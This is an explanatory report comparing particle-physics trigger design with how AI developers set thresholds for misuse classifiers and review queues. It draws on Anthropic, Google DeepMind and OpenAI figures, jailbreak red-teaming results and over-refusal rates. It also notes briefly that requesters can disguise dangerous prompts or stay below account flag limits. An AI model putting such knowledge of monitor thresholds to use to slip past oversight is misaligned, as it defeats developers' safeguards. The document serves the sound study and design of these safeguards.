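Nobody can calculate the numerator of the likelihood ratio for an unknown signal. An anomaly score roughly stands in for the denominator, ranking events by how rarely background events look like them. This ranking is best only if the new signal is equally likely to appear anywhere in the space of measurements, and the shape of that space depends on which measurements physicists feed into the network.

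CMS runs two anomaly detectors on different measurements. AXOL1TL uses particles that the trigger has reconstructed: up to ten jets, four muons and four electrons or photons, plus the missing transverse momentum. CICADA uses raw energy deposits across the calorimeter, before the trigger has grouped them into particles, so it can detect diffuse sprays of low-energy particles that the reconstruction might miss. Both have to produce a score in under 100 nanoseconds. CICADA meets this limit by using a small network trained to imitate the scores of a larger autoencoder.

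The CMS Collaboration's *Unsupervised anomaly detection for real-time data acquisition in the CMS experiment* (2026) reports that the two detectors selected more than four billion events in 2024. The hardware stage's other selections would all have rejected almost 740 million of these, or about 18%. Vami's *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment* (2026) reports that these unique events used less than 1% of the hardware stage's output. According to Giacalone's *Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation* (2026), the fifth version of AXOL1TL, introduced in 2025, caught more events than the fourth for most simulated new signals at the same total rate.

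ATLAS has moved more slowly. Its anomaly detector, GELATO, has one autoencoder in the hardware stage and another in the software stage. *Machine Learning on Heterogeneous, Edge, and Quantum Hardware for Particle Physics* (Gonski, Ott and colleagues, 2026) reports that in tests on simulated new signals, GELATO raised efficiency by 5 to 70% in the hardware stage and 3 to 30% in the software stage. The target is 500 unique events a second from the hardware stage, half a percent of that stage's limit. When Giacalone reviewed the field in May 2026, GELATO was passing only about one event a second in the hardware stage, and the software stage was recording one every ten seconds.

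These triggers have not yet found a new particle. The best evidence that they work is that the events AXOL1TL saved show clear peaks from two known particles, the J/ψ and the Z boson, although the network wasn't trained to look for either. The rarer Z boson stands out more strongly, as expected if the score reflects rarity. But the CMS Collaboration found that both triggers are more likely to select busy, energetic events, most of which ordinary triggers already collect.

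CMS has also used anomaly detection on stored data, where it is easier to compare with the alternatives. In a search for heavy particles that decay into unusual jets, it tried five methods, each of which kept the most anomalous 1% of events. All five were more sensitive than a search that ignored the jets' internal structure, but less sensitive than one designed for the particular signal. None found an excess above three standard deviations, and claiming a discovery usually requires five.

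### Reserving a share

Physicists can reserve a share of bandwidth in advance for an anomaly detector, which competes with selections that have proven uses. Without a reserved share, the detector might get nothing if it received only what the other selections left over. If physicists instead allocated bandwidth purely by efficiency for known signals, it would tend to lose to selections designed for those signals.

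Emami and colleagues tested this on a simplified trigger with two selections. One kept events with a large total jet energy, and the other kept anomalous events. The total limit was 100 kHz (100,000 events a second), and they reserved half of it for events that only the anomaly detector caught. They also wanted to keep catching 90% of top-quark pairs, a well-understood signal. Their software adjusted both thresholds as conditions changed, to minimise

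$$C = \frac{|R - 100|}{4} + \frac{|\epsilon_{\text{top}} - 0.9|}{0.05} + \frac{|R_{\text{anomaly}} - 50|}{16},$$

with the rates in kHz. The denominators set how much each kind of error matters. Being 5 percentage points off the top-quark target costs as much as being 4 kHz off the total rate or 16 kHz off the reserved share.

In simulation, the software kept the total close to 100 kHz and gave the anomaly detector about half of it. The top-quark efficiency only just met its target. Even an idealised version given the next batch of events in advance couldn't always meet all three aims. A similar version worked on real CMS data from 2016.

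The 90% here is a target that the software can trade off against other goals, and the formula penalises efficiencies above it as well as below. A true efficiency floor would rule out any threshold that gave an efficiency below 0.9 and would add no penalty above it. The difference could matter for dangerous content, because a developer who promises to catch 90% of biological-weapons requests presumably doesn't want the software to catch fewer in exchange for a better spread elsewhere.

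Counting only the events that no other trigger catches is useful, because about four fifths of what the CMS detectors selected in 2024 would have passed another trigger anyway. A share measured in total selections would mostly have gone to duplicates.

### What a reserved share of review would need

A developer could set aside some of its reviewers' time for exchanges that look unusual but that none of its classifiers flagged. It would first need to choose the inputs for a model of ordinary traffic and train it on a random sample of exchanges. An exchange with ordinary wording can still produce unusual internal activations in the guarded model, or the reverse, so it may be worth running two detectors, as CMS does.

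The threshold would have to change as the traffic changes. CMS found that changes in the beam or the detector shift its anomaly scores, so it ties its thresholds to a rate and expects to retrain the networks periodically. A developer could use a simpler method because its reviews don't have to start within microseconds. At the end of each day, it could send reviewers the 50 strangest exchanges that nothing else had flagged. Users would already have their answers by then, so this would help discover a new kind of danger but wouldn't stop the first examples of it.

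The number of reviews needed for each discovery depends on the detector's precision, the fraction of flagged exchanges that are dangerous. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a service handles 10 million exchanges a day and that 10 of them involve a danger nobody has described. The detector's enrichment, its efficiency divided by its false-positive rate, is how many times more likely it is to flag a dangerous exchange than a harmless one. Multiplying the enrichment by the prevalence, here one in a million, gives the approximate precision.

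| Enrichment | Reviews per discovery | Days per discovery at 50 reviews a day |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 (random choice) | 1,000,000 | 20,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 20 |

A detector that flags 1% of traffic can achieve an enrichment of at most 100, which requires catching every dangerous exchange. Flagging only 50 exchanges in 10 million allows a much higher enrichment, but only if the new danger is among the very strangest exchanges on the service. Even in the bottom row, 999 of every 1,000 reviews are false alarms.

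Unusual exchanges may also take longer to review, because the reviewer has no description of what to look for. Emami and colleagues similarly assumed that an event from the anomaly detector takes four times as much computing at the next stage as one from the jet-energy selection. When they set their software to save computing, it relied more on the jet-energy selection. If the same factor applied to human reviewers, 50 unusual exchanges would take as long as 200 ordinary reviews. If 2% of those ordinary reviews would have found something dangerous, the developer would give up four known catches a day. At an enrichment of 1,000, it would give up 80 known catches for each new discovery.

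That could still be a good trade, because the first example of a new danger is more useful than the hundredth of an old one. Once reviewers have described the new danger, the developer can train a classifier for it, and CMS's results suggest that a detector built for a known target will do better than a general one. But reserving half of the review time, as Emami and colleagues did with bandwidth, would be hard to defend. The shares CMS and ATLAS have chosen in practice, around 1% or less, seem a more sensible starting point.

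Physicists can also tolerate false alarms more easily than reviewers. They don't need to know which individual events came from a new particle, because they can detect a small excess at one mass among thousands of background events. In one test, CMS physicists trained a classifier on an unlabelled sample, and it picked out top quarks. They then worked out the particle's mass and typical decay from what the selected events had in common. Reviewers could look for clusters of similar exchanges in the same way, but they would miss a person who asks a single dangerous question. People can also disguise dangerous requests as ordinary ones, a problem physicists don't face with particles.

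Most unusual exchanges will be unusual for harmless reasons, such as a rare language or an obscure profession. A developer that refused them automatically would mostly burden people who are simply in a minority, so an anomaly score is much better for choosing what to review than what to block.

ATLAS began by monitoring GELATO's rate without letting it select any events. A developer could try an anomaly detector in the same way, and could measure its enrichment by leaving a known category of harm out of its training data. If cyberattack requests were left out, for instance, the share of them that reached the daily top 50 would show how well the detector finds at least one kind of harm it wasn't trained on.

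## How do AI developers set classifier thresholds today?

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published rules for setting classifier thresholds. Anthropic fixes the share of ordinary conversations it is willing to refuse and accepts the resulting efficiency, much as ATLAS fixes its data rate. Google DeepMind gives each kind of error a weight and picks the threshold with the lowest weighted total of errors. OpenAI describes how its safeguards respond at several levels, from a single request to a whole organisation, but says little about where it sets its thresholds.

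### A fixed refusal rate

For their research, Cunningham and colleagues set each classifier's threshold so that it refuses 0.1% of WildChat conversations. This amounts to sorting the conversations by score and putting the threshold just below the top thousandth. Like ATLAS's rule, this method requires no examples of what the filter is meant to catch.

Fixing the refusal rate lets the researchers compare classifiers by efficiency. They collected about 7,000 exchanges in which red-teamers, people who attack a system to test it, tried to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. At a refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat, about 1.4% of these attacks got past the best probe, which read every layer of the guarded model. Probes that read fewer layers missed more attacks.

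The first stage of the two-stage system follows a different rule because a false positive there uses computing time but doesn't deny the user an answer. The researchers made its threshold loose enough to flag the "vast majority" of examples from internal red-teaming, which sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage. They set the second classifier's threshold by the usual 0.1% rule.

A threshold chosen on public conversations won't produce exactly the same refusal rate on a company's own traffic. The older pair of classifiers refused 0.073% of production traffic and the single classifier that replaced it refused 0.038%, so WildChat overstated refusals by factors of about 1.4 and 2.6. The mismatch favoured users in both cases, but the method doesn't guarantee that it will.

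The finished system flagged 0.05% of traffic in a December 2025 shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the classifiers scored real traffic without acting on it. Anthropic's first system, from 2025, refused 0.38% of production traffic and added 23% to the computing cost, which limited where the company could use it. Anthropic says the new system adds about 1%.

The new design probably accounts for little of the drop in refusals. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design and set its threshold by the WildChat rule, it refused only 0.073% of production traffic. More than nine tenths of the fall from 0.38% to 0.05% therefore occurred without the new design. A stricter threshold may explain much of it, although the training data, the guarded model and the traffic could also have changed. The new design more clearly reduces computation and improves resistance to attack.

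A single refusal rate also doesn't show who gets refused, and two classifiers with the same rate can treat chemists very differently. At the same 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat, the probe flagged more benign scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

### Budgets on small samples

*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* shows that whole systems can be compared fairly when they have the same refusal budget. The study tested two ways of using the Jev filter. A single gate blocked every prompt that scored at least 0.5. A tiered version blocked prompts that scored at least 0.9 and admitted those below 0.3. For prompts in between, the guarded model wrote an answer, and Jev scored it before the user could see it.

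At these settings, the tiered version refused 4.0% of XSTest's harmless prompts, against 10.8% for the single gate. But it also let the model answer 5.6% of harmful prompts, against 2.4%. The two versions sat at different operating points, so the researchers retuned both to the same refusal rates:

| Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered, single gate | Harmful prompts answered, tiered |
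|---:|---:|---:|
| 4% | 4.6% | 3.9% |
| 10% | 2.4% | 2.1% |

Most of the original difference in refusals came from the choice of thresholds. The second look at the answer helped only slightly, and the advantage disappeared in tests on prompts that the researchers hadn't used for tuning.

These refusal rates are far above Anthropic's because XSTest's harmless prompts are meant to sound alarming. One asks how best to choke an opponent in judo, and both versions of the filter blocked it. A filter that refuses 4% of such prompts could still refuse a very small share of ordinary traffic.

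The study also tested whether a budget holds on new data. The researchers used 60% of the prompts to choose thresholds that refused at most 10% of the harmless ones, then applied those thresholds to the other 40%. XSTest has only 250 harmless prompts, which left 100 for this test, and both versions refused 14 of them. If the true rate were exactly 10%, chance would still produce 14 or more refusals about one time in eight, so the overshoot is weak evidence that anything went wrong. It does show that a sample this small gives only a rough estimate of the refusal rate.

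Lower rates need much larger samples. If a developer tests $n$ harmless conversations at a false-positive rate $f$, the expected number of flags is $nf$, and it typically varies by about $\sqrt{nf}$. The relative uncertainty is then

$$\frac{\sqrt{nf}}{nf} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{nf}}.$$

If a classifier flags 0.1% of conversations, a sample of 10,000 gives about 10 flags, so the measured rate has an uncertainty of roughly 30%. Reducing that to 10% takes 100,000 conversations. XSTest's 250 prompts would give a quarter of a flag on average, too few to set a threshold at this level. ATLAS has the same problem when predicting trigger rates, and one way it deals with this is by using samples of around a million events.

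### Google DeepMind's weighted errors

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes that look for prompts seeking help with cyberattacks. They choose the threshold $\tau$ that minimises a weighted average of error rates,

$$\tau^* = \arg\min_\tau \frac{\sum_i w_i\, e_i(\tau)}{\sum_i w_i},$$

where $e_i$ is the error rate on the $i$-th collection of prompts. For harmless prompts it is the false-positive rate, and for attacks it is the share missed. The weights are:

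- 50 for false positives on ordinary traffic
- 5 for misses
- 2 for false positives on benign security questions, such as a request to explain a past data breach

The researchers want the probe to almost never flag an ordinary prompt, but they accept occasional flags on benign security questions. They also say that "true negatives are very rare", but they evidently mean true attacks.

The weight of 2 has less influence than the formula suggests. The data on which the researchers choose the threshold include ordinary prompts and attacks but no benign security questions. With one error rate of each kind, the rule reduces to minimising

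$$10 f(\tau) + \bigl(1 - \epsilon(\tau)\bigr).$$

The weight of 2 matters only later, when they use the same formula to score finished probes on test data.

Under the simplified rule, lowering the threshold is worthwhile as long as each extra percentage point of false positives adds more than ten points of efficiency. The best threshold is where the slope of the ROC curve falls to 10. That slope is also a likelihood ratio, so a score at the threshold is ten times as common among attacks as among ordinary prompts. The weights apply to rates, so what they imply for a single prompt depends on how rare attacks are.

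An invented classifier shows how much the weights matter. In the last two columns, lower is better.

| False-positive rate | Efficiency | Error with misses weighted 5 | Error with misses weighted 1 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 70% | 31 | 35 |
| 0.5% | 85% | 20 | 40 |
| 2.0% | 92% | 28 | 108 |

The fourth column uses $50f + (1-\epsilon)$, and both columns are in percentage points. The middle row is best under Google DeepMind's final weights. The top row is best if misses have a weight of 1, or if false positives are limited to 0.1%.

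Kramár and colleagues did start with a weight of 1. They raised it to 5 because the probes were missing far too many attacks. The change had a large effect on a probe designed by AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses a language model to write and improve programs:

| Error on test data | Misses weighted 1 | Misses weighted 5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Short ordinary prompts flagged | 0.05% | 0.1% |
| Long ordinary prompts flagged | 0.25% | 1.72% |
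| Short benign security questions flagged | 2.01% | 5.37% |
| Short attacks missed | 23.67% | 9.74% |
| Long attacks missed | 30.30% | 4.76% |

Some of the difference may come from using a different version of the probe rather than from the threshold. The researchers trained each type of probe 100 times from different random starting points and kept the version with the lowest weighted error, so new weights could change which version they kept.

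The table also shows that a threshold chosen on short prompts can behave differently on long ones, which a developer who checked only short prompts would miss. In the most extreme case, another probe flagged 1.12% of short ordinary prompts and 82% of long ones, many of which contained whole software repositories. That probe's score depends on the highest values anywhere in the prompt, and a very long prompt has many more places where a high value can occur.

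### What each rule holds fixed

On a smooth ROC curve, a developer can reach the same threshold with either rule, because every point on the curve corresponds to some budget and some ratio of weights. But the two rules have different effects when the classifier changes. Suppose the invented classifier improves and now catches 88% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 0.1% and 91% at 0.5%. A developer with a 0.1% budget stays at 0.1%, and efficiency rises from 70% to 88%. Under Google DeepMind's weights, where a lower score is better, the 0.1% setting now scores 13 and the 0.5% setting scores 14, so the developer moves from 0.5% to 0.1%. Efficiency rises only from 85% to 88%, but false alarms fall by four fifths.

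The weighted rule can also hurt users. Suppose a classifier for a new kind of attack catches 20% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 0.1% and 60% at a rate of 3%. The weighted errors are 81 and 70, so the rule selects the second setting, which flags 30 times as many harmless prompts. A false-positive budget below 3% would have ruled out that setting, but the classifier would then have missed 80% of the attacks.

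Kramár and colleagues also tried hard limits on false positives, but found the resulting measure's sudden jumps confusing. Two nearly identical probes can get very different scores if one falls just inside the limit and the other just outside. Evans and colleagues avoid such jumps at LHCb by cutting a trigger's efficiency in proportion to how far it exceeds the rate limit. Software for tuning content classifiers could do the same, but the developer would still have to check the final threshold against the actual limit.

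### OpenAI's thresholds for requests and accounts

OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-6 Astra start with a fast classifier that detects whether a conversation concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a second, reasoning model classifies the response using a written list of threats and blocks it if it falls in a high-risk category. For some higher-risk uses, OpenAI also has classifiers that read the model's activations and pause the answer while a separate check determines whether it is harmful.

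The second model sorts responses into categories, so its operating point depends partly on the wording of a policy. Kramár and colleagues saw a similar effect when they asked Gemini models for a direct verdict on each prompt. They tried nine versions of the instructions and found that changing the wording traded misses against false positives, which made it a clumsy way of moving a threshold. None of the new versions beat the original on both.

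OpenAI also acts on patterns across many requests. *Cybersecurity checks*, its guide for programmers who use its most cyber-capable models, says the company may temporarily cut off access when suspicious activity passes "defined thresholds". If the programmer's organisation gives each user an identifier, OpenAI can limit one user after human review and warnings. Otherwise it may cut off the whole organisation. It can also block individual requests from customers whose data it has agreed not to retain, presumably because it has less history to examine later.

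Counting an account's flags over time can help a developer a great deal. Triggers have no equivalent of an account, because one collision gives no information about the source of the next. Suppose a developer reviews any account with five flags in a month, and each ordinary request has a 0.1% chance of a false flag. Someone who sends 1,000 ordinary requests that month has about a 0.4% chance of reaching five flags, while someone who makes 20 dangerous requests, each with a 50% chance of a flag, has a more than 99% chance. The developer can therefore act on accounts with some confidence even when the classifier misses half of the dangerous requests.

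The same counting also penalises people whose legitimate work looks suspicious. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests flagged 6.7% of short benign security questions. At that rate, a security researcher who asked 100 such questions in a month would have about an 80% chance of reaching five flags. A large organisation that passes on a million ordinary requests a month would collect about 1,000 false flags at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, so a fixed limit on its total would make little sense. Identifiers for individual users solve that problem, but the security researcher would still be just as likely to reach five flags.

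OpenAI accommodates specialists mainly by applying different limits to different accounts. For accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk, Astra refuses most dual-use cyber requests, which could help either attackers or defenders, even where the standard policy allows them. OpenAI also examines more of these users' activity across conversations. Approved defenders can get looser limits through a programme called Daybreak Blue. With this access, Astra completed 92% of the tasks in OpenAI's tests that involved writing a demonstration exploit, compared with 2.4% without it.

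Such differences make statistical sense if the account's history or the approval process is informative. The odds that a request is dangerous equal the odds before anyone reads it multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the evidence in it. If dangerous requests are 100 times rarer among approved defenders, a developer can require 100 times stronger evidence before blocking one. But an attacker who takes over an approved account also gets the looser boundary. OpenAI's threat model includes this, and individuals must turn on extra account security to use Daybreak Blue.

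### The figures that developers publish

Developers have published some efficiencies together with the matching false-positive rates, though on very different tests:

| System | Dangerous material caught | Harmless material stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2025 classifiers | About 95% of jailbreaks that would otherwise have worked | 0.38% of harmless queries, beyond the model's own refusals |
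| Google DeepMind's selected probe | 91.4% of short cyberattack prompts | 0.7% of short ordinary prompts; 6.7% of short benign security questions |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with safeguards | 82.9% of biology requests that it should refuse | 4.7% of benign requests in the same test |

Readers can't use the table to rank the developers, because the attacks differ in difficulty and the harmless material ranges from everyday traffic to specialist questions. The Astra figures come from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. They also include refusals by the model itself, so they don't measure the classifiers alone.

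SecureBio's results for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol show why it matters how benign requests are categorized. Sol refused 66.2% of the requests it should have refused and stopped about 1% of the benign ones. Astra catches more dangerous requests but stops nearly five times as many benign ones. Under Google DeepMind's weights, if the benign requests counted as ordinary traffic, each percentage point of false positives would weigh ten times as much as a point of misses, and Sol would have the lower weighted error, 44 to Astra's 64. If they counted as specialist questions, a point of false positives would weigh only 0.4 times as much as a point of misses, and Astra would have the lower error, 19 to Sol's 34. The second reading seems closer for a test about dangerous biology, but a developer could defend either.

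Other published figures are less informative. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. If the amount of such activity and the definition of harm stayed the same, the earlier safeguards blocked at most about 10% of it. But the increase could also reflect more attacks or a broader definition, and the figure doesn't show how many harmless requests the safeguards blocked.

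In a 2025 technical report on its gpt-oss-safeguard models, OpenAI gives its internal safety reasoner an F1 score of 82.8% on a public moderation dataset. F1 combines efficiency and precision into one number:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{efficiency}}{\text{precision} + \text{efficiency}}.$$

A score of 82.8% could mean that a model catches 71% of harmful items with no false alarms, or that it catches every harmful item but only 71% of its flags are correct. This difference matters a great deal when choosing a threshold.

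In its system card for Astra, OpenAI evaluates its misuse monitors on a deliberately difficult mix of borderline real cases, conversations found by its investigators, and synthetic examples, so the results don't show how often the monitors flag ordinary traffic. In its guide for programmers, OpenAI says only that it expects the cyber checks to affect a "small portion" of traffic. Neither document gives the number of flags that triggers a review or a loss of access. Google DeepMind's error rates come from test collections rather than live use, though its findings informed the probes that now protect Gemini. Anthropic has published refusal rates on production traffic for several of its systems, but no efficiency for its retrained biology classifier.

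Some secrecy is reasonable, because a user who knew an account's exact limit could stay just below it. OpenAI says it leaves information useful to attackers out of its public summary. Publishing a false-positive rate on ordinary traffic would help attackers much less, and it would show outsiders how often a safeguard wrongly flags harmless users.

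## What does limited review capacity imply when dangerous outputs are rare?

When dangerous outputs are rare, most of what reviewers read is harmless, even if the classifier is good. A developer with few reviewers can raise the threshold so that reviewers spend more of their time on dangerous outputs, but the classifier then misses more of them. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many false alarms the developer would accept to avoid one miss, a number that every threshold implies even if nobody chose it.

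### Ten million exchanges a day

Suppose a hypothetical service handles 10 million exchanges a day, of which 100 are dangerous, a prevalence of 1 in 100,000. Its classifier flags 5,000 exchanges a day, or 0.05% of traffic, the same share as the finished system that Cunningham and colleagues described. If it catches 90 of the 100 dangerous exchanges, its efficiency is 90% but its precision is only 1.8%.

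Now suppose the reviewers can read only 500 flags a day. If the developer raises the threshold until the classifier flags only 500 exchanges, it might catch 60 dangerous ones. Precision would rise to 12%, but the classifier would miss 40 dangerous exchanges instead of 10. The table also includes a setting halfway between these two.

| Flags a day | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Precision | Extra false alarms per extra catch |
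|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 500 | 60 | 40 | 440 | 12% | |
| 1,500 | 78 | 22 | 1,422 | 5.2% | 55 |
| 5,000 | 90 | 10 | 4,910 | 1.8% | 291 |

Increasing the number of flags from 500 to 5,000 catches 30 more dangerous outputs and adds 4,470 false alarms, or 149 per extra catch. The looser setting is better than the stricter one only if missing a dangerous output is worse than 149 false alarms.

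That figure is an average, and the last column shows how much the rate varies. The first 18 extra catches brought 55 false alarms each, and the last 12 brought 291 each. If a miss is exactly as bad as 149 false alarms, the total harm is equivalent to 6,400 false alarms at both the tightest and loosest settings, but only 4,700 at the middle setting.

### How rare are the real cases?

Developers seldom publish prevalence. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) is an exception, with estimates for three kinds of conversation:

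| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---:|---:|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or thoughts | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

These figures describe users who may be in trouble, not dangerous outputs. At these rates, 10 million messages would include 1,000 to 5,000 of each kind, 10 to 50 times the 100 dangerous exchanges in the example. Serious requests for help with weapons are probably much rarer than signs of distress, so the example's rate of 1 in 100,000 may be too high for them.

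OpenAI warns that its estimates could change materially, since even a detector with a false-positive rate of 0.01% would wrongly flag about as many messages as truly show signs of psychosis or mania. A simple count of its flags could therefore be double the real number. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Among a million people, a test that was right 99% of the time would correctly flag 99 of the 100 who were ill, but it would also flag 9,999 who were healthy.

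The unit of review also appears to matter. In the table, signs of psychosis or mania are seven times as common among users as among messages. A reviewer who looks at whole accounts is therefore more likely to find these signs in each case, but has more to read.

### From costs to a threshold

The figure of 149 came from comparing two particular settings. To find the best threshold in general, let $C_M$ be the cost of a miss and $C_F$ the cost of a false alarm. With prevalence $\pi$, efficiency $\epsilon$ and false-positive rate $f$, the average cost per exchange is

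$$\pi\,(1-\epsilon(t))\,C_M + (1-\pi)\,f(t)\,C_F.$$

Lowering the threshold a little raises $\epsilon$ by $d\epsilon$ and $f$ by $df$. This is worthwhile as long as the misses avoided, $\pi\,d\epsilon\,C_M$, outweigh the false alarms added, $(1-\pi)\,df\,C_F$. At the best threshold the two are equal, so

$$\frac{d\epsilon}{df} = \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\cdot\frac{C_F}{C_M}.$$

The left side is the slope of the ROC curve, which equals the likelihood ratio at the threshold. The Neyman–Pearson lemma gives the order in which to flag exchanges, from the highest likelihood ratio to the lowest. The prevalence of dangerous outputs and the consequences of each type of error determine how far down that order to go.

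If a miss is as bad as 149 false alarms and 1 in 100,000 exchanges is dangerous, the required likelihood ratio is about 671, meaning the developer should flag an exchange only if its score is at least about 671 times as common among dangerous exchanges as among harmless ones.

The rule looks simpler in terms of the probability $p$ that an exchange is dangerous. The developer should flag it when

$$p > \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M},$$

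which is 1 in 150 here. Prevalence has dropped out of the formula because a correct probability already takes it into account.

However, a classifier's score often isn't a correct probability, because developers commonly train classifiers on data with a much higher share of dangerous examples than real traffic. If half the training examples were dangerous, a score of 0.5 means the evidence favours neither side, so the true probability on the invented service is still 1 in 100,000. A score of 0.999 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 999, which makes the true probability about 1%. A developer who treated that score as near certainty and blocked the user's account would be wrong about 99 times out of 100.

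### What Google DeepMind's weights imply

Such a ratio can easily go unnoticed, as in the probes that Google DeepMind built for Gemini. Kramár and colleagues give the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic a weight of 50 and the miss rate a weight of 5. Because the two rates have very different denominators, this weighting does not by itself show a strong preference for leaving ordinary users alone.

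On the invented service, one miss raises the miss rate by a whole percentage point, because there are only 100 dangerous exchanges. One false alarm raises the false-positive rate by about one ten-millionth. After weighting, the miss adds 0.05 to the total and the false alarm adds 0.000005. In general,

$$\frac{C_M}{C_F} = \frac{5}{50}\cdot\frac{1-\pi}{\pi} \approx \frac{1}{10\,\pi},$$

so at a prevalence of 1 in 100,000 the weights value one miss at about 10,000 false alarms. At 1 in 1,000 they would value it at about 100. A developer who wanted the ratio to be 149 at the lower prevalence would need to weight false positives about 671 times as heavily as misses, instead of ten times.

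This doesn't show that the weights are wrong. The researchers adjusted them based on the error rates that resulted, and 10,000 false alarms may be acceptable if each one only triggers a quick check by another model. Accepting that many would make little sense if people had to review each one. At the selected probe's error rates on short prompts, the invented service would produce about 70,000 flags a day, of which 91 would be real, and its reviewers could read fewer than 1% of all the flags.

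### Sorting the queue

A developer can find many more dangerous exchanges with 500 reviews by reading the highest-scoring flags first. If reviewers took the 5,000 flags in order of arrival and stopped after 500, they would find about 9 of the 90 dangerous exchanges. If they started with the highest scores, they would find 60. Reading in order of arrival works like a prescale, and reading by score works like a higher threshold.

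Once the queue is sorted by score, the flagging threshold hardly affects what the reviewers read. They read the same 500 exchanges whether the classifier flags 1,500 or 5,000. Sorting causes some delay, because nobody can tell which flags are the day's highest until the day is over. Picking the top 20 or so each hour would be quicker, but reviewers would miss a few dangerous exchanges when several arrive together.

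A sorted queue also shows how much another reviewer would catch. The next 1,000 flags contain 18 dangerous exchanges, or one in every 56. If a review takes five minutes, each extra catch requires between four and five hours of work. A developer who knows this and still stops at 500 has judged that a catch isn't worth that much work. That judgement could be sensible for minor fraud, but it would be hard to justify for help with a biological weapon.

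More reviewers would also make more mistakes. Suppose each reviewer misjudges 5% of what they read. If they read the top 500 flags, they would confirm 57 dangerous exchanges and wrongly confirm 22 harmless ones, so 72% of the confirmed cases would be dangerous. If they read all 5,000, they would confirm about 86 dangerous exchanges and 246 harmless ones, so only 26% would be dangerous. Ten times the staff would catch about 50% more dangerous exchanges, but most of the users they acted against would be innocent.

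An error rate of 5% may be optimistic for difficult material. OpenAI found that clinicians rating ChatGPT's answers to users in distress agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. Those were hard cases, though, and many false alarms would be easier to dismiss.

### Separate thresholds for blocking and review

Automatically blocking a harmless exchange has different consequences from sending it to a reviewer, so there is no reason for the two actions to share a threshold.

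Let the cost of one needless review be 1, and suppose that reviewing a dangerous exchange is worth 149. Review then pays when the probability of danger is above 1 in 150, as before. Automatic blocking might be worth 300, because it stops the answer from reaching the user at all, but it might cost a harmless user 30. Compared with review, blocking gains an extra 151 if the exchange is dangerous and loses an extra 29 if it isn't. It is the better choice when

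$$p > \frac{29}{29+151} \approx 16\%.$$

The service would block above 16%, send anything between 0.67% and 16% to reviewers, and let the rest through.

The order reverses when refusing an answer is less of a burden than reviewing it. A refusal may be a small nuisance to someone who can rephrase the question, while human review takes paid time and lets a stranger read a private conversation. The service could then refuse all 5,000 flagged exchanges automatically, which would block 90 dangerous answers and 4,910 harmless ones. Reviewers would read only the 500 highest-scoring exchanges, to decide whether to act against the accounts behind them.

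A lower threshold for review is useful only if the review is accurate. The tiered filter in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* automatically checked the model's answers to borderline prompts. It blocked 13 of the 79 answers it checked, 7 to harmful prompts and 6 to harmless ones. This reduced the share of harmful prompts answered from 6.5% to 5.6%, but raised the share of harmless prompts refused from 1.6% to 4.0%. One likely weakness is that the check evaluated each answer without its prompt.

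The ratio of seven good blocks to six bad ones comes from a test in which nearly three quarters of the prompts were harmful. If only 1 in 100,000 were harmful, the same blocking rates would give about 250,000 bad blocks for each good one. The ratio in ordinary traffic would be much better, because the harmless test prompts were deliberately alarming. Still, a ratio measured on a mostly harmful test set does not indicate the ratio in use.

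### Is the riskiest flag the best one to review?

Sorting by score assumes that a reviewer can do equally much about every dangerous exchange. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, argue that this is often false. They study wrong answers rather than dangerous ones, and propose ranking each answer by

$$\text{review value} = \frac{r \times c \times h}{q},$$

where $r$ is the estimated risk that the answer is wrong, $c$ is how readily a reviewer could fix it, $h$ is how much harm it would do and $q$ is the cost of the review.

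Their benchmark has 720 answers to questions about financial reports and scientific claims. Half are correct, and half contain errors the researchers introduced on purpose. In the main test, reviewers can check 20% of the answers, or 144. The researchers count an error as repaired only if the source material provides a definite correction, as with a wrong number copied from a table.

| Order of review | Wrong answers never reviewed | Wrong answers left after repairs |
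|---|---:|---:|
| Risk alone | 60.5% | 88.1% |
| Review value | 60.0% | 71.6% |

Both queues consist almost entirely of wrong answers, so they contain almost the same number of them. With 360 wrong answers and 144 reviews, at least 60% of the wrong answers must go unread. But the queue sorted by review value contains about 102 that a reviewer can repair, against 43 in the other. The gain also appeared when the researchers used a stronger error detector and changed only the order of the queue.

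When the researchers weighted errors by severity, the new order left more harm unreviewed than sorting by risk did. It sent reviewers to nearly all of the wrong numbers, which are easy to fix, and to none of the answers that overstated how widely a finding applies. In screening for dangerous content, a similar order could put simple scams ahead of a complicated weapons case. A developer could prevent this by reserving some reviews for the most serious categories.

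The benchmark also differs greatly from a real safety queue. The researchers assigned the fixability and harm values themselves, by type of error, without measuring what human reviewers can do. When they randomly shifted the numbers behind the fixability values by up to 0.3, the new order still performed better in 84% of trials. They also tested lower rates of wrong answers, down to 5%, but that is 5,000 times the prevalence on the invented service.

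Risk probably matters more when danger is that rare. In the benchmark, $c \times h$ varies less than sixfold between types of error. On the invented service, the chance that a flag is real falls from 12% among the top 500 to 0.3% among the last 3,500, a factor of 35. Sorting by risk would still provide most of the benefit, unless the harms differed as much as those of fraud and biological weapons.

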